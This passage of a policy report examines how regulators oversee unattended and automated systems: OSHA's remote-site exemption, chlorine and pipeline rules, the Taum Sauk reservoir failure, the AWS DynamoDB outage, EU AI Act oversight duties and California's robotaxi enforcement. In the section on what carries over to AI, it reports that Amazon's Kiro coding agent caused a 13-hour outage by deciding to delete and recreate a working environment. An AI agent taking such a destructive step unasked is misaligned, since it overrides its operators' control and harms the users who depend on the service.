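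The exemption also removes a duty to investigate near misses. California's SB 53 has no such duty. A covered company must investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release in the workplace or "could reasonably have resulted in" one, and must start within 48 hours, while the evidence is fresh. It must record the contributing factors, address the recommendations and keep the report for five years. The rule does not require the company to send the report to OSHA, so other companies may learn nothing from it.

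### One-ton cylinders and no bathroom

In December 1997 an official in Alaska's labor department asked federal OSHA about a water treatment plant with two 2-million-gallon tanks and a chlorine building. Its workers were based at a wastewater plant about four miles away. They spent an average of 1.5 working hours a day checking the site, plus 2.5 hours once a week and 6.5 hours once a month.

The chlorine came in one-ton cylinders. Monitors in the cylinder room could set off remote alarms, and fans would draw any leaking gas into a scrubber, a tank that could neutralise the contents of a full cylinder. The site had no facilities for permanent staff, such as vending machines or a bathroom.

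OSHA (1998) replied in one sentence that the plant would count as a normally unoccupied remote facility. It gave no reasons, so the reply does not show whether the decision depended on the scrubber, the visiting hours or the lack of a bathroom. The exemption does not require a scrubber or an alarm, so the owner could have let both decay without breaking this rule. The correspondence also gave the distance to the workers' base but not to anyone's home, although the definition requires a site to be remote from other "persons".

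Seven years later, the Alaska reply became a standard for gas sites. A consultant had asked about a natural gas plant, Facility A, that once had permanent staff. A new owner moved the staff to Facility B, about five miles away, and turned Facility A into a compressor station that still dried gas and stored liquids. Workers visited every day for 1.5 to 2 hours, with longer maintenance visits perhaps once a month. The plant's office and bathroom were still there, but the consultant said workers used them only as a convenience and possible shelter.

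OSHA (2005) accepted that Facility A was remote but said it could not tell whether workers visited only periodically. It did not comment on the bathroom. The exemption would apply if workers spent no more time on site than at the water plant, where OSHA put the total at 1.5 worker-hours a day and 14.5 a week. The weekly figure matches the sum of the Alaska visits, with 10.5 hours for daily checks, 2.5 hours for the weekly visit and 1.5 hours for the monthly visit when averaged per week.

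If workers visit one at a time, a site that just meets this yardstick is empty for 91% of the week. A worker who spends two hours a day at Facility A exceeds the daily figure by half an hour, which may decide whether the owner can rely on the exemption. The extra half hour does not change how much gas is on the site, and it may make the site safer by giving the worker more time to find a fault. The health officials' standards for unattended water plants require an on-site check at least once a day, but OSHA's yardstick gives an owner a reason to keep such checks short.

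Similarly, the bathroom is sensible evidence of whether people are stationed at a site, which is why both descriptions mentioned it, but it does not affect what would happen if a cylinder leaked.

OSHA has been stricter about distance within a single property. The US Department of Energy asked about the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil store, where workers visited some of the well pads only occasionally. OSHA (1993) told the department to consider the pads as part of the entire work site, because a distant corner of a large facility does not count as remote. The federal pipeline safety office could not regulate the reserve because the pipeline statute's definition of a "person" did not include the federal government, so only OSHA's rules applied.

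### Counting chlorine instead of workers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a separate rule to protect the public, which OSHA cannot do. eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* defines the public as everyone except employees and contractors at the site. The rule covers any process with more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance, whether or not anyone works there. The two agencies have separate legal authority, according to EPA's *Why are industries exempt under OSHA's PSM subject to RMP?*, so an exemption from one rule is not an exemption from the other.

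OSHA's rule applies to chlorine at 1,500 pounds or more, and EPA's applies above 2,500 pounds. A one-ton cylinder holds 2,000 pounds, so on its own it falls under OSHA's rule but not EPA's. Two connected cylinders hold 4,000 pounds, enough for both rules to apply. Two separate cylinders also count together if they are close enough that one release could involve both.

| Chlorine in one process | Site with permanent staff | Normally unoccupied remote site |
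|---|---|---|
| One cylinder, 2,000 pounds | OSHA's rule only | Neither rule |
| Two connected cylinders, 4,000 pounds | Both rules | EPA's rule only |

Chlorine from one cylinder can do harm miles away. EPA's *Supplemental Risk Management Program Guidance for Wastewater Treatment Plants* models a worst case in which the whole cylinder empties outdoors in ten minutes, in calm conditions with a light wind. Chlorine at 3 parts per million, EPA's limit, would reach 3 miles in open country and 1.3 miles in a built-up area. The workers' base in the 1998 letter was about four miles from the plant, beyond that distance, but anyone living within three miles might not have been safe. A sealed building with a working scrubber would greatly shrink the cloud, but neither rule requires the owner of an unoccupied site with one cylinder to keep the scrubber working.

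Adding a second cylinder brings the site under EPA's rule. The modelled worst case stays the same, because EPA's method uses the largest single vessel, but a leak is more likely with two cylinders. A quantity threshold is therefore only a rough measure of danger, though much better than working hours.

The 1998 letter did not give the number of cylinders in use together, so it is unclear whether the plant was large enough for EPA's rule to apply. This made no practical difference at the time, because the first deadline for complying with EPA's rule was June 1999. OSHA's rule was the only one of the two that companies already had to follow, and OSHA had exempted the plant from it.

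An owner outside both rules still has some duties. The Clean Air Act requires owners to identify the hazards of accidental releases, maintain a safe facility and limit the consequences of any release, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act 112(r)*. This general duty applies regardless of the amount stored, according to *EPA Region 1 Letter to Drinking Water and WWTPs regarding Chlorine*, reproduced by SAFTENG. EPA's regional office had seen problems such as chlorine cylinders standing outside without protection. But the general duty sets no timetable for tests or audits. An inspector has to show what a careful owner would have done, usually by pointing to industry standards.

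EPA also has lighter rules for remote sites, but the owner must show that a process qualifies. EPA (1996) set minimal requirements, known as Program 1, for processes that could not affect the public in an accident. The owner must model the worst case and show that it would not reach any home, school, park or other place the public uses. The process must also have caused no death, injury or environmental clean-up off the site in the previous five years. OSHA's definition of "remote" requires no such calculation and sets no distance. During the rulemaking, the American Petroleum Institute suggested 4,000 feet from populated or industrial areas. Chlorine from a one-ton cylinder could travel four times that far in open country.

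OSHA's exemption for unoccupied remote sites still affects how strictly EPA protects the neighbours. EPA's strictest tier, Program 3, is nearly identical to OSHA's rule, and a water plant enters it only if OSHA's rule applies to it. Suppose a permanently staffed plant in Program 3 has two connected cylinders within reach of a village. If the same plant were unstaffed and OSHA treated it as unoccupied and remote, it would drop to Program 2, whose simpler prevention programme gives the villagers less protection from the same danger.

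A plant's program level can also depend on who employs its workers. Federal OSHA does not cover city employees, so in states such as Texas, where federal OSHA enforces workplace law, a wastewater plant run by city employees is generally in Program 2. If the city hires a contractor to run it, the plant moves to Program 3 unless it qualifies for Program 1.

The 2024 amendments to EPA's rule require companies to provide backup power by May 2027 for the equipment that monitors covered processes for releases. This would be especially useful at unattended sites. Without backup power, an outage can disable the alarm and the pump together. EPA now wants to cut back the amendments. Its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) aims to remove burdens where no specific data show that the rule reduces accidental releases. Such data will be hardest to collect at sites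 where nobody is around to see a small leak.

### Counting the neighbours of a pipeline

Nobody works beside most of a buried gas pipeline, so regulators cannot base their rules on staffing and count nearby buildings instead. eCFR's *Class locations* describes a strip that extends 220 yards on either side of the pipe along any continuous mile. The number of buildings in the strip determines the class, which limits how much stress the operator may put on the steel.

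| Class | What is near the pipe | Maximum design stress, as a share of the steel's yield strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 or fewer buildings for people, or an offshore area | 72% |
| 2 | 11 to 45 buildings | 60% |
| 3 | 46 or more buildings, or a well-used place such as a playground within 100 yards | 50% |
| 4 | Mostly buildings of four or more storeys | 40% |

A pipeline allowed to run at 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi) in Class 1 would be limited to about 690 psi in Class 3 unless the operator used thicker or stronger steel.

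Pipeline regulators have had to decide who counts as a neighbour. PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety agency, has discussed an example in which a ten-flat block and a single house are enough for Class 2, because each flat counts as a building. DeLeon, an acting director of the federal pipeline safety office, once told a caller that a church would require Class 3 but a cemetery would not. DeLeon thought human occupancy probably meant that people lived in a place or spent a significant part of the day there. Like the arguments over Facility A's visiting hours, these concern how long people are present, but here the people are those an accident could hurt.

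A strip of fixed width is crude, because a large pipe at high pressure can burn people much farther away than a small one. Federal rules therefore also use a potential impact radius, the distance within which a ruptured gas pipeline could seriously harm people or property:

r = 0.69 × √(p × d²)

Here r is the radius in feet, p is the maximum allowed pressure in psi and d is the pipe's diameter in inches. The formula reflects the heat from burning gas. The amount of gas escaping from a broken pipe is proportional to the pressure and the area of the opening, and therefore to p × d². The heat reaching a person falls with the square of the distance, so the distance at which it becomes dangerous rises with the square root of p × d². Doubling the diameter doubles the radius, while doubling the pressure increases it by about 41%.

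The danger zone around a 30-inch pipe at 1,000 psi has a radius of about 655 feet, almost the same as the 660 feet (220 yards) in the class rules. For a 42-inch pipe at 1,440 psi, the radius is about 1,100 feet, so a house 900 feet away would be inside the danger zone but outside the strip covered by the class rules. Operators use the radius to find places where a rupture would do the most harm, such as a circle containing 20 or more buildings, and must assess the condition of the pipe there on a regular schedule. US dam regulators also classify dams by what a failure would do downstream.

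Rural gathering lines, which carry gas from wells to processing plants and larger pipelines, were long exempt from most federal safety rules. Congress left them out of the 1968 pipeline safety law, when they were mostly small, low-pressure lines in places where few people lived. In 2006 regulators began covering riskier lines near groups of homes, but not those in Class 1, the most sparsely populated areas. By then shale drilling was starting to bring wider gathering lines that ran at pressures similar to those of major pipelines. In August 2018 an unregulated gathering line exploded near Midland, Texas, and killed a three-year-old girl.

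A federal rule issued in November 2021 required operators of all onshore gas gathering lines to report accidents and file yearly data, which added more than 400,000 miles of pipe to the reporting system. It also applied safety requirements to tens of thousands of miles of high-pressure rural lines at least 8.625 inches in diameter. For lines up to 16 inches in diameter, operators can skip several of those requirements if no occupied building or similar site is close enough. This exception is reasonable because it depends on who could be hurt. The reporting duty has no such exception. That matters because operators previously did not have to report accidents on these lines, so regulators had little data for judging the risk and could not treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

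### Who notices a leak

The class system has a weakness in monitoring because the places with the fewest people to hurt also have the fewest people to notice a leak. In the federal leak detection study mentioned earlier, which used accident reports that operators filed between January 2010 and July 2012, control rooms identified only about one leak in six. The rest came to light in other ways, such as through company crews, aerial patrols, emergency services or passers-by.

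Small leaks are hard for instruments to find. Many systems compare the amount entering a pipe with the amount leaving it, and they have to allow for normal variation. If such a system can detect only losses of 1% or more, an oil pipeline carrying 100,000 barrels a day could lose almost 1,000 barrels every day without setting off the alarm. A farmer might notice the smell or the dead grass within hours. But a complete rupture makes the pressure fall sharply, so a control room may know about it before anyone on the ground.

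Scheduled patrols only partly replace the farmer. Away from road and railway crossings, operators must patrol a gas transmission line at least once a year in Class 1 and four times a year in Class 4. If only an annual patrol could find a leak, and the leak was equally likely to start on any day, it would last six months on average. The danger to people may still be small if the leak is gas in open country, but six months of oil leaking near a river could be far worse than a rupture reported the same day. Having fewer neighbours may justify weaker steel, but it is also a reason to add instruments or patrols.

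### Judging the exemption

Moving workers away from chlorine makes them safer, and the American Petroleum Institute was right that inspectors have limited time. OSHA can defend the exemption as protecting workers, which is the job Congress gave it.

The exemption is harder to defend where it removes duties that prevent chemical leaks. A quantity threshold gives owners a reason to store less, and guidance attached to OSHA's rule suggests smaller shipments and dispersed storage to reduce the risk. The exemption instead gives owners a reason to move staff elsewhere, even if the chemicals stay. At Facility A, coverage may have ended because the workers' base moved five miles, although the site still held gas and flammable liquids.

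OSHA could keep the exemption for duties that mainly serve workers, such as employee consultation. EPA could then require equipment tests, reviews of changes and near-miss investigations wherever the worst release could reach the public, and could lower its chlorine threshold to OSHA's 1,500 pounds. A single cylinder would still qualify for Program 1 unless it were near people, such as those in a school. Small water utilities would pay much of the cost. Some would probably avoid it by switching from chlorine gas to liquid bleach, which would also remove the danger of a ruptured cylinder releasing a chlorine cloud.

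## Unattended control of dams, grids and cloud services

OSHA's exemption can end an owner's duties when workers leave a remote chemical site, but a company that runs a hydropower dam under a licence from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) keeps its duties when the control room is empty. A mountaintop reservoir in Missouri burst before dawn in December 2005 with nobody on duty, less than four months after FERC had inspected the project.

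### A reservoir with no spillway

The reservoir belonged to Taum Sauk, a plant that stores energy by pumping water up a mountain at night, when the grid has spare power, and releasing it through turbines by day. A ring of piled rock, topped by a ten-foot concrete wall, held the water in. It had no spillway for overflow. Almost all the water came in through the pumps, so the designers relied on automatic controls to switch them off in time.

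AmerenUE controlled the Taum Sauk plant by microwave link from another site. According to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), staff were on duty from 7:00 am to 6:30 pm, when the reservoir was emptying. Pumping usually started around 9:30 or 10:00 pm and stopped by 6:30 am. Only the superintendent, who lived on the site, was therefore there while the reservoir was filling and the pumps could overfill it.

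Ameren replaced the level sensors in autumn 2004, when it lined the reservoir to reduce leaks. The new pressure gauges, which measure depth by the weight of water above them, hung inside long plastic pipes. The fixings holding the pipes later gave way, and the pipes bowed and lifted the gauges. With less water above them, the gauges showed a level lower than the real one, by about four feet on the night of the failure.

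The new equipment also reduced the safety margin. The old depth gauge had sunk about a foot along with the wall, so when it read 1,596 feet above sea level, the water was really at 1,595. The new markings were accurate, but Ameren kept the same target, so the water rose a foot higher and the gap between it and the lowest part of the wall shrank from about two feet to one.

Two backup probes, which signal when water touches them, should have detected any overfilling, but both were higher than the lowest part of the wall.

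| On the night of the failure | Feet above sea level |
|---|---|
| Highest level shown by the gauges | 1,593.7 |
| Lowest part of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Lower backup probe | 1,597.4 |
| Upper backup probe | 1,597.7 |
| Actual peak, as FERC estimated it | 1,597.6 to 1,597.8 |

Ameren had meant to put the probes at about 1,596 feet. In December 2004, after false shutdowns, a consulting engineer had them raised and added a one-minute delay so that passing waves would not stop the pumps. In February 2005 the engineer changed the software so that the pumps would stop only if both probes were wet. FERC found no written reason for this change. The engineer guessed that it was meant to match a similar change to the low-level probes, which had been causing false shutdowns of the generators.

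After the last change, both probes had to respond to stop the pumps, where previously either one could. Suppose, with invented figures, that each probe independently fails to respond one time in twenty. If either probe can stop the pumps, the protection fails only when both probes fail, which is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25% of the time. If both must respond, it fails when either probe fails, which is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or nearly 10% of the time, 39 times as often. The change also makes false shutdowns much rarer, which would have been attractive at a plant with a history of them.

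The data showed signs of trouble about six hours before the dam failed. At 11:20 pm on 13 December, the gauges showed the water dropping 1.5 feet in a minute, although both pumps were running. Over 20 minutes, the reading rose by about one foot instead of about three. The control system recorded all this but had no alarm for implausible readings.

Water eventually reached the lower probe, but the software required a signal from both probes, so the emergency stop never ran. FERC calculated that a stop triggered by either probe after ten seconds would have kept at least 3.6 inches of water from going over the wall. But by then water would already have been about five inches deep over the lowest section, so the stop might not have saved the dam.

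### Twenty-five minutes

The dam gave way at about 5:15 am. More than a billion gallons ran down the mountain within 25 minutes, and the flow peaked at about nine times what the emergency plan had assumed. The flood destroyed a state park superintendent's home and injured all five people in it, including three young children who spent weeks in hospital. Nobody died, partly because the park's campground was almost empty in December.

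At 5:38 the remote operator logged abnormal readings, and at 5:40 phoned the plant superintendent. By then the reservoir was almost empty. A minute later a motorist called emergency services about water on the road. Ameren had scheduled its annual emergency drill for that day, and the dispatcher asked the sheriff whether the call was part of it.

Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2006), Ameren agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty and $5 million for projects in the area. It neither admitted nor denied the alleged violations.

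### A duty to report near misses

FERC requires dam licence holders to report any condition that affects a project's safety, even if nobody is hurt. This requirement is broader than the near-miss rule California could have written for AI, and it was in force throughout the autumn of 2005.

On 25 September, workers saw wind driving so much water over the wall that the superintendent compared it to Niagara Falls in an email. One of them phoned the remote operator, who started the generators to lower the water. Two days later, staff found that the gauge readings didn't match the visible water level. In early October they discovered the loose pipes. They lowered the pumps' shut-off level by two feet and ordered parts, but had trouble scheduling a diver, and the pipes were still unrepaired in December.

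Ameren did not tell FERC about any of this until after the breach. FERC's enforcement staff alleged four failures to report and argued that timely reports might have prevented the disaster. A near-miss rule would not have helped California either if OpenAI had failed to report, and a regulator may not learn of such a failure until after an accident.

FERC had also missed how little room there was between the upper probe and the top of the wall. In December 2004, Ameren sent it a drawing that put the probe at 1,596.9 feet, about an inch below the lowest part of the wall as Ameren had measured it a month earlier. Someone would have had to compare the drawing with the wall measurements to notice the problem, and FERC asked for no follow-up after its August 2005 inspection.

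The settlement required Ameren to appoint a chief dam safety engineer who can order work or generation to stop and must approve changes to control systems in advance. Outside auditors must also assess the safety programme. FERC extended part of this approach to other companies in 2012, when it began requiring a formal safety programme from owners of all dams in its two higher hazard classes. *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022) added this requirement to FERC's regulations.

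The rebuilt reservoir returned to service in 2010 with much better monitoring. Witt's *Taum Sauk Pumped Storage Energy Center* lists pressure and radar sensors, two kinds of backup switch, checks on pump running times, and a well-lit depth gauge under a continuous video camera. These measure the level in different ways, so one loose pipe should not make them all wrong. The plan that FERC (2007) reviewed also included an overflow structure to release excess water safely if the pumps fail to stop.

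A dam's hazard class, like a pipeline's class, depends on the people an accident could reach. A high rating generally means that a failure will probably kill someone, according to eCFR. Guidance on Dam Toolbox rates a dam "significant", the middle class, if a failure would cause economic or environmental losses but no expected deaths. The class affects how large the spillway must be and what duties apply after construction, according to FERC's *Dam Safety Program* (2020). This system reasonably puts lives first, but it can rank a dam whose failure would cut off a city's water below one that threatens a single house.

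### How two programs erased an address

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, lost its DynamoDB database service in its northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time. Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS uses software to keep hundreds of thousands of the DNS records for it up to date. One program, the Planner, creates new lists of addresses, and three independent copies of another, the Enactor, put them into effect.

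AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two Enactors removed the live record:

1. The first Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced newer lists, and the second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the new list with its old one.
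4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old list as out of date, although it was now the one in use.

The deletion left the service with no addresses and the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. AWS ran three Enactors so that the system could keep working if one failed, but nothing stopped them from interfering with each other.

Engineers started work immediately and found the cause within 50 minutes. They restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14.5 hours because other automated systems had trouble recovering. One of them, which manages AWS's physical servers, tried to reconnect with so many at once that its attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several fixes before slowing incoming work and restarting parts of the system. Later, automatic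 health checks took working equipment out of service until engineers switched off the feature responsible.

Customers could not open AWS support cases for almost three hours, which removed one way for them to report problems. AWS already knew about the outage, but a company that relied on complaints might not have known. The outage also affected people who had never dealt with AWS. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

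AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. Its account describes the technology in detail but does not estimate customers' losses.

### What carries over to AI

Ameren's controller followed fixed rules, and AWS's account describes conventional automation, so neither system was a modern AI agent. But an AI agent running the pumps would have made the same mistake if it had trusted the same gauges. Two agents editing the same records could also repeat the AWS failure if each checked once and acted later. The remedy in both cases is to check again at the moment of acting, using a separate source of information where possible.

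An agent adds the risk that it will choose an action its operators never considered. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption the previous December by deciding to delete and recreate a working environment. Amazon said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one region of China, and blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions rather than the AI. Both explanations can be true, because the permissions limited how much damage the agent could do.

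### Counting lost service

Some rules already require a report when a system loses a certain amount of service. US electricity companies must file a disturbance report with the Department of Energy within an hour if they suffer an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of firm demand for 15 minutes. They have six hours to file if more than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour.

Under the Federal Communications Commission's main test for telephone outages, a company must generally report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user minutes (the number of users multiplied by the outage's length in minutes). An outage affecting 30,000 people for half an hour meets this threshold, as does one affecting 1,500 people for ten hours.

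The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For cloud companies, an implementing regulation defines an incident as significant if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. Reduced service also counts if it lasts more than an hour and affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is fewer.

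| Rule | Taum Sauk | AWS outage |
|---|---|---|
| US electricity report | Probably not, because the plant was using power and FERC's report describes no customers losing it | No, because the electricity supply did not fail |
| US telephone outage report | No | Probably not for the cloud service itself, though calls handled through AWS's call-centre product also failed |
| NIS2 | Outside the EU, but faulty control data at a similar European plant could qualify | Probably, if enough EU users lost service |
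| FERC's safety-condition rule | Yes, from September 2005 | No |

The Taum Sauk reservoir failure injured five people but would probably not have triggered either of the US service-loss rules. Rules for infrastructure that can flood a valley therefore need a trigger for dangerous conditions as well as one for lost service.

### Europe's rules for AI in infrastructure

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The act's introductory text gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. An AI system that replaced Ameren's backup probes would probably count as high-risk. It is less clear whether one that replaced AWS's address software would, because that software's main job is to keep a service running.

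The act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. They have two days to report such a disruption. The word "irreversible" seriously limits this last category. AWS restored nearly everything within a day, so a similar outage caused by AI might not count. A flood like the one at Taum Sauk would probably count because of the injuries and environmental damage.

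Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand each system's limits, notice problems, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. An organisation that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to apply to infrastructure systems in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

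In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, plan for the AI to fail, and avoid letting large language models make safety decisions.

### Putting a person back in the loop

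SB 833, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have required human oversight of AI that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure. A person would have had to monitor the system in real time and approve its actions before it carried them out.

Requiring human approval would probably not have prevented the Taum Sauk failure. The remote operator could already see the plant's readings. If the software had needed permission to keep pumping that morning, the operator would have seen a level of about 1,593 feet, which was below the cut-off, and would have had little reason to refuse. The worker who raised the alarm in September had better information because they were standing near the wall.

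Constant monitoring is also hard to sustain. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with volunteers who had to watch an automated engine monitor while doing other tasks in a simple flight simulation. The volunteers caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when it varied. A control system that works properly every night for months may therefore be especially hard to monitor.

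Supporters of human oversight can reply that this is an argument for giving overseers enough information, time and authority to act. Under those conditions, the AWS engineers could investigate the fault, repair the records and switch off automation that was making things worse. But asking them to approve every routine change to hundreds of thousands of records would make little sense, and they might well have approved the clean-up that caused the fault, since deleting old lists was normal.

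Time was the main problem at Taum Sauk. In September the remote operator called the superintendent for confirmation before starting the generators. The superintendent estimated that about half an hour may have passed between the first sighting and the response. In December the reservoir emptied in less than half an hour.

Software could have given people more time by stopping the pumps when the readings no longer made sense. The health officials' standards for unattended water plants take this approach, but it is harder to apply to a power grid or a cloud service, where stopping can cause harm. At Taum Sauk, stopping the pumps would only have left Ameren with less stored energy. If the pumps had stopped at 11:20 pm, someone would have had the rest of the night to go up and check the water.

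## Driverless cars and the missing driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, make an illegal U-turn in front of them. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that the officers could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver, so the department posted photographs of the stop. The problem was different at Taum Sauk, where FERC had a party it could hold responsible but did not hear about the danger in time.

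### Why a ticket needed a driver

Under California's older rules, an officer had to issue a moving violation to a licensed person. That person paid the fine, and the violation also counted against their driving licence, according to Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), in the Los Angeles Times report *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). After enough violations, the state can suspend the licence. Suspension may be the most useful part of the system for other road users, because it can take a dangerous driver off the road before anyone gets hurt.

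Parking enforcement had no such problem, because a parking ticket goes to the vehicle's owner. Waymo's cars collected 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, with fines totalling nearly $1 million, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that one Waymo was driving around the city in November with a ticket stuck to its windscreen.

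### A notice for the manufacturer

A 2024 law, AB 1777, created a substitute for the moving violation called a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. Police have been able to use it since 1 July 2026. The procedure comes from California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) and from a legislative hearing paper, the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026):

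1. A police officer sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer writes down the alleged violation, the number plate, the date, time and place, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged.
3. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address.
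4. The manufacturer has 72 hours from receiving the notice to pass it to the DMV. It has only 24 hours if the officer marked the notice for priority review because the driving appeared to put others in danger.
5. The DMV reviews the incident. It can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering, and it decides what the company has to fix.

If the company cannot correct the problem, or keeps breaking the rules, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company fails to hand over a notice on time.

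Priority review covers near misses. An officer who sees a robotaxi swerve towards a cyclist can require a report within a day, even if the cyclist is unharmed.

The DMV gets the notice only from the company accused of the violation. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and according to the committee's paper, it is unclear how the police could check that the notice had arrived. The deadline runs from "receipt", but the DMV's memo does not explain whether a company receives a notice when an officer puts it in an empty car or when an employee finds it. Requiring the police to send a copy directly to the DMV would solve both problems.

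### Reports that need no witness

A notice also requires an officer to be present. In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that the known cases of robotaxis stopping in traffic were probably a fraction of the total, partly because few people are on the streets late at night to notice them. The DMV learned of such cases from social media and the news, according to the committee's paper.

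Regulations that the DMV adopted in April 2026 therefore add reporting triggers based on the state of the system. A company must report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report must include how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars got stuck at once.

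Companies that are still testing must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, so a quick touch of the brakes does not count. Many of these events will be harmless, and some will be good driving, but a cluster at one junction could alert the DMV to a software problem there before a car hits anyone.

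### Reaching a person within 30 seconds

A police officer who needs a car moved can normally ask the driver. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive in person.

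Since July 2026, companies have had to staff a dedicated emergency line whenever their driverless cars are on public roads. A remote operator who knows the cars' situation must answer within 30 seconds. Each passenger car also needs a voice link that lets an officer beside it reach an operator just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the officer move it, or make it move as the officer directs.

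Emergency officials can also send a company a message closing an area to its cars, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or stay away. This limit applies only to sending the instruction, so a car in heavy traffic may remain in the area much longer. A company whose cars violate the closure risks permit restrictions or suspension, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

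### No fine

The obvious criticism of the notice is that it carries no penalty for the company. According to the committee's paper for legislators, the law sets none, and it was unclear what action, if any, the DMV would take after receiving a notice. A human driver who made the San Bruno U-turn would have known roughly what penalty to expect.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He saw some merit in the argument that keeping score is enough to motivate a company, but thought the real test was what happens as a result. The parking tickets support his view. Waymo's fines of nearly $1 million over 18 months come to about $12,000 a week, and the company now serves more than half a million trips a week nationwide. The number of tickets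 kept rising, although the fleet was growing too.

The DMV replies that it controls the permit. For a company whose whole business is driving, losing access to a city or a type of road could cost far more than any traffic fine. The threat is credible only if the DMV will carry it out, as it did in November.

### The freeway order

Waymo had already tried once to fix the problem and failed. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, and it paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Its recall filing listed more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo updated its software and began returning to freeways in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting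 to run on freeways again*).

Two incidents in November led to the DMV's order. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car appeared to try to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

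The order took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. It bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, but allows rides on other streets. Potter dates the two incidents to 5 and 6 November, but Maxwell dates the second to 10 November. Either way, the DMV acted within a week of the first incident.

According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, Groveman said the DMV had found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. The police incident contributed to the order but was not the basis for this finding. Groveman noted that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective action.

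Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and the published accounts of the Interstate 280 incident mention none either. The DMV still acted, because of the danger to road workers. By contrast, California's emergency office had judged that OpenAI's July intrusion fell short of SB 53's threshold.

It is unclear whether the new notices played any part. The DMV's public explanation does not mention them, and the DMV could have learned of the incidents from the highway patrol, road crews or the widely shared video. There appears to be no public count of the notices police have issued since July. The DMV lists notices among the data that manufacturers must report, so it should be able to produce a count. Until it does, the freeway order is good evidence that the permit works as a sanction, but it does not show that the notices are an effective warning.

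Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume service. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the DMV could not have ordered. It had been offering these rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

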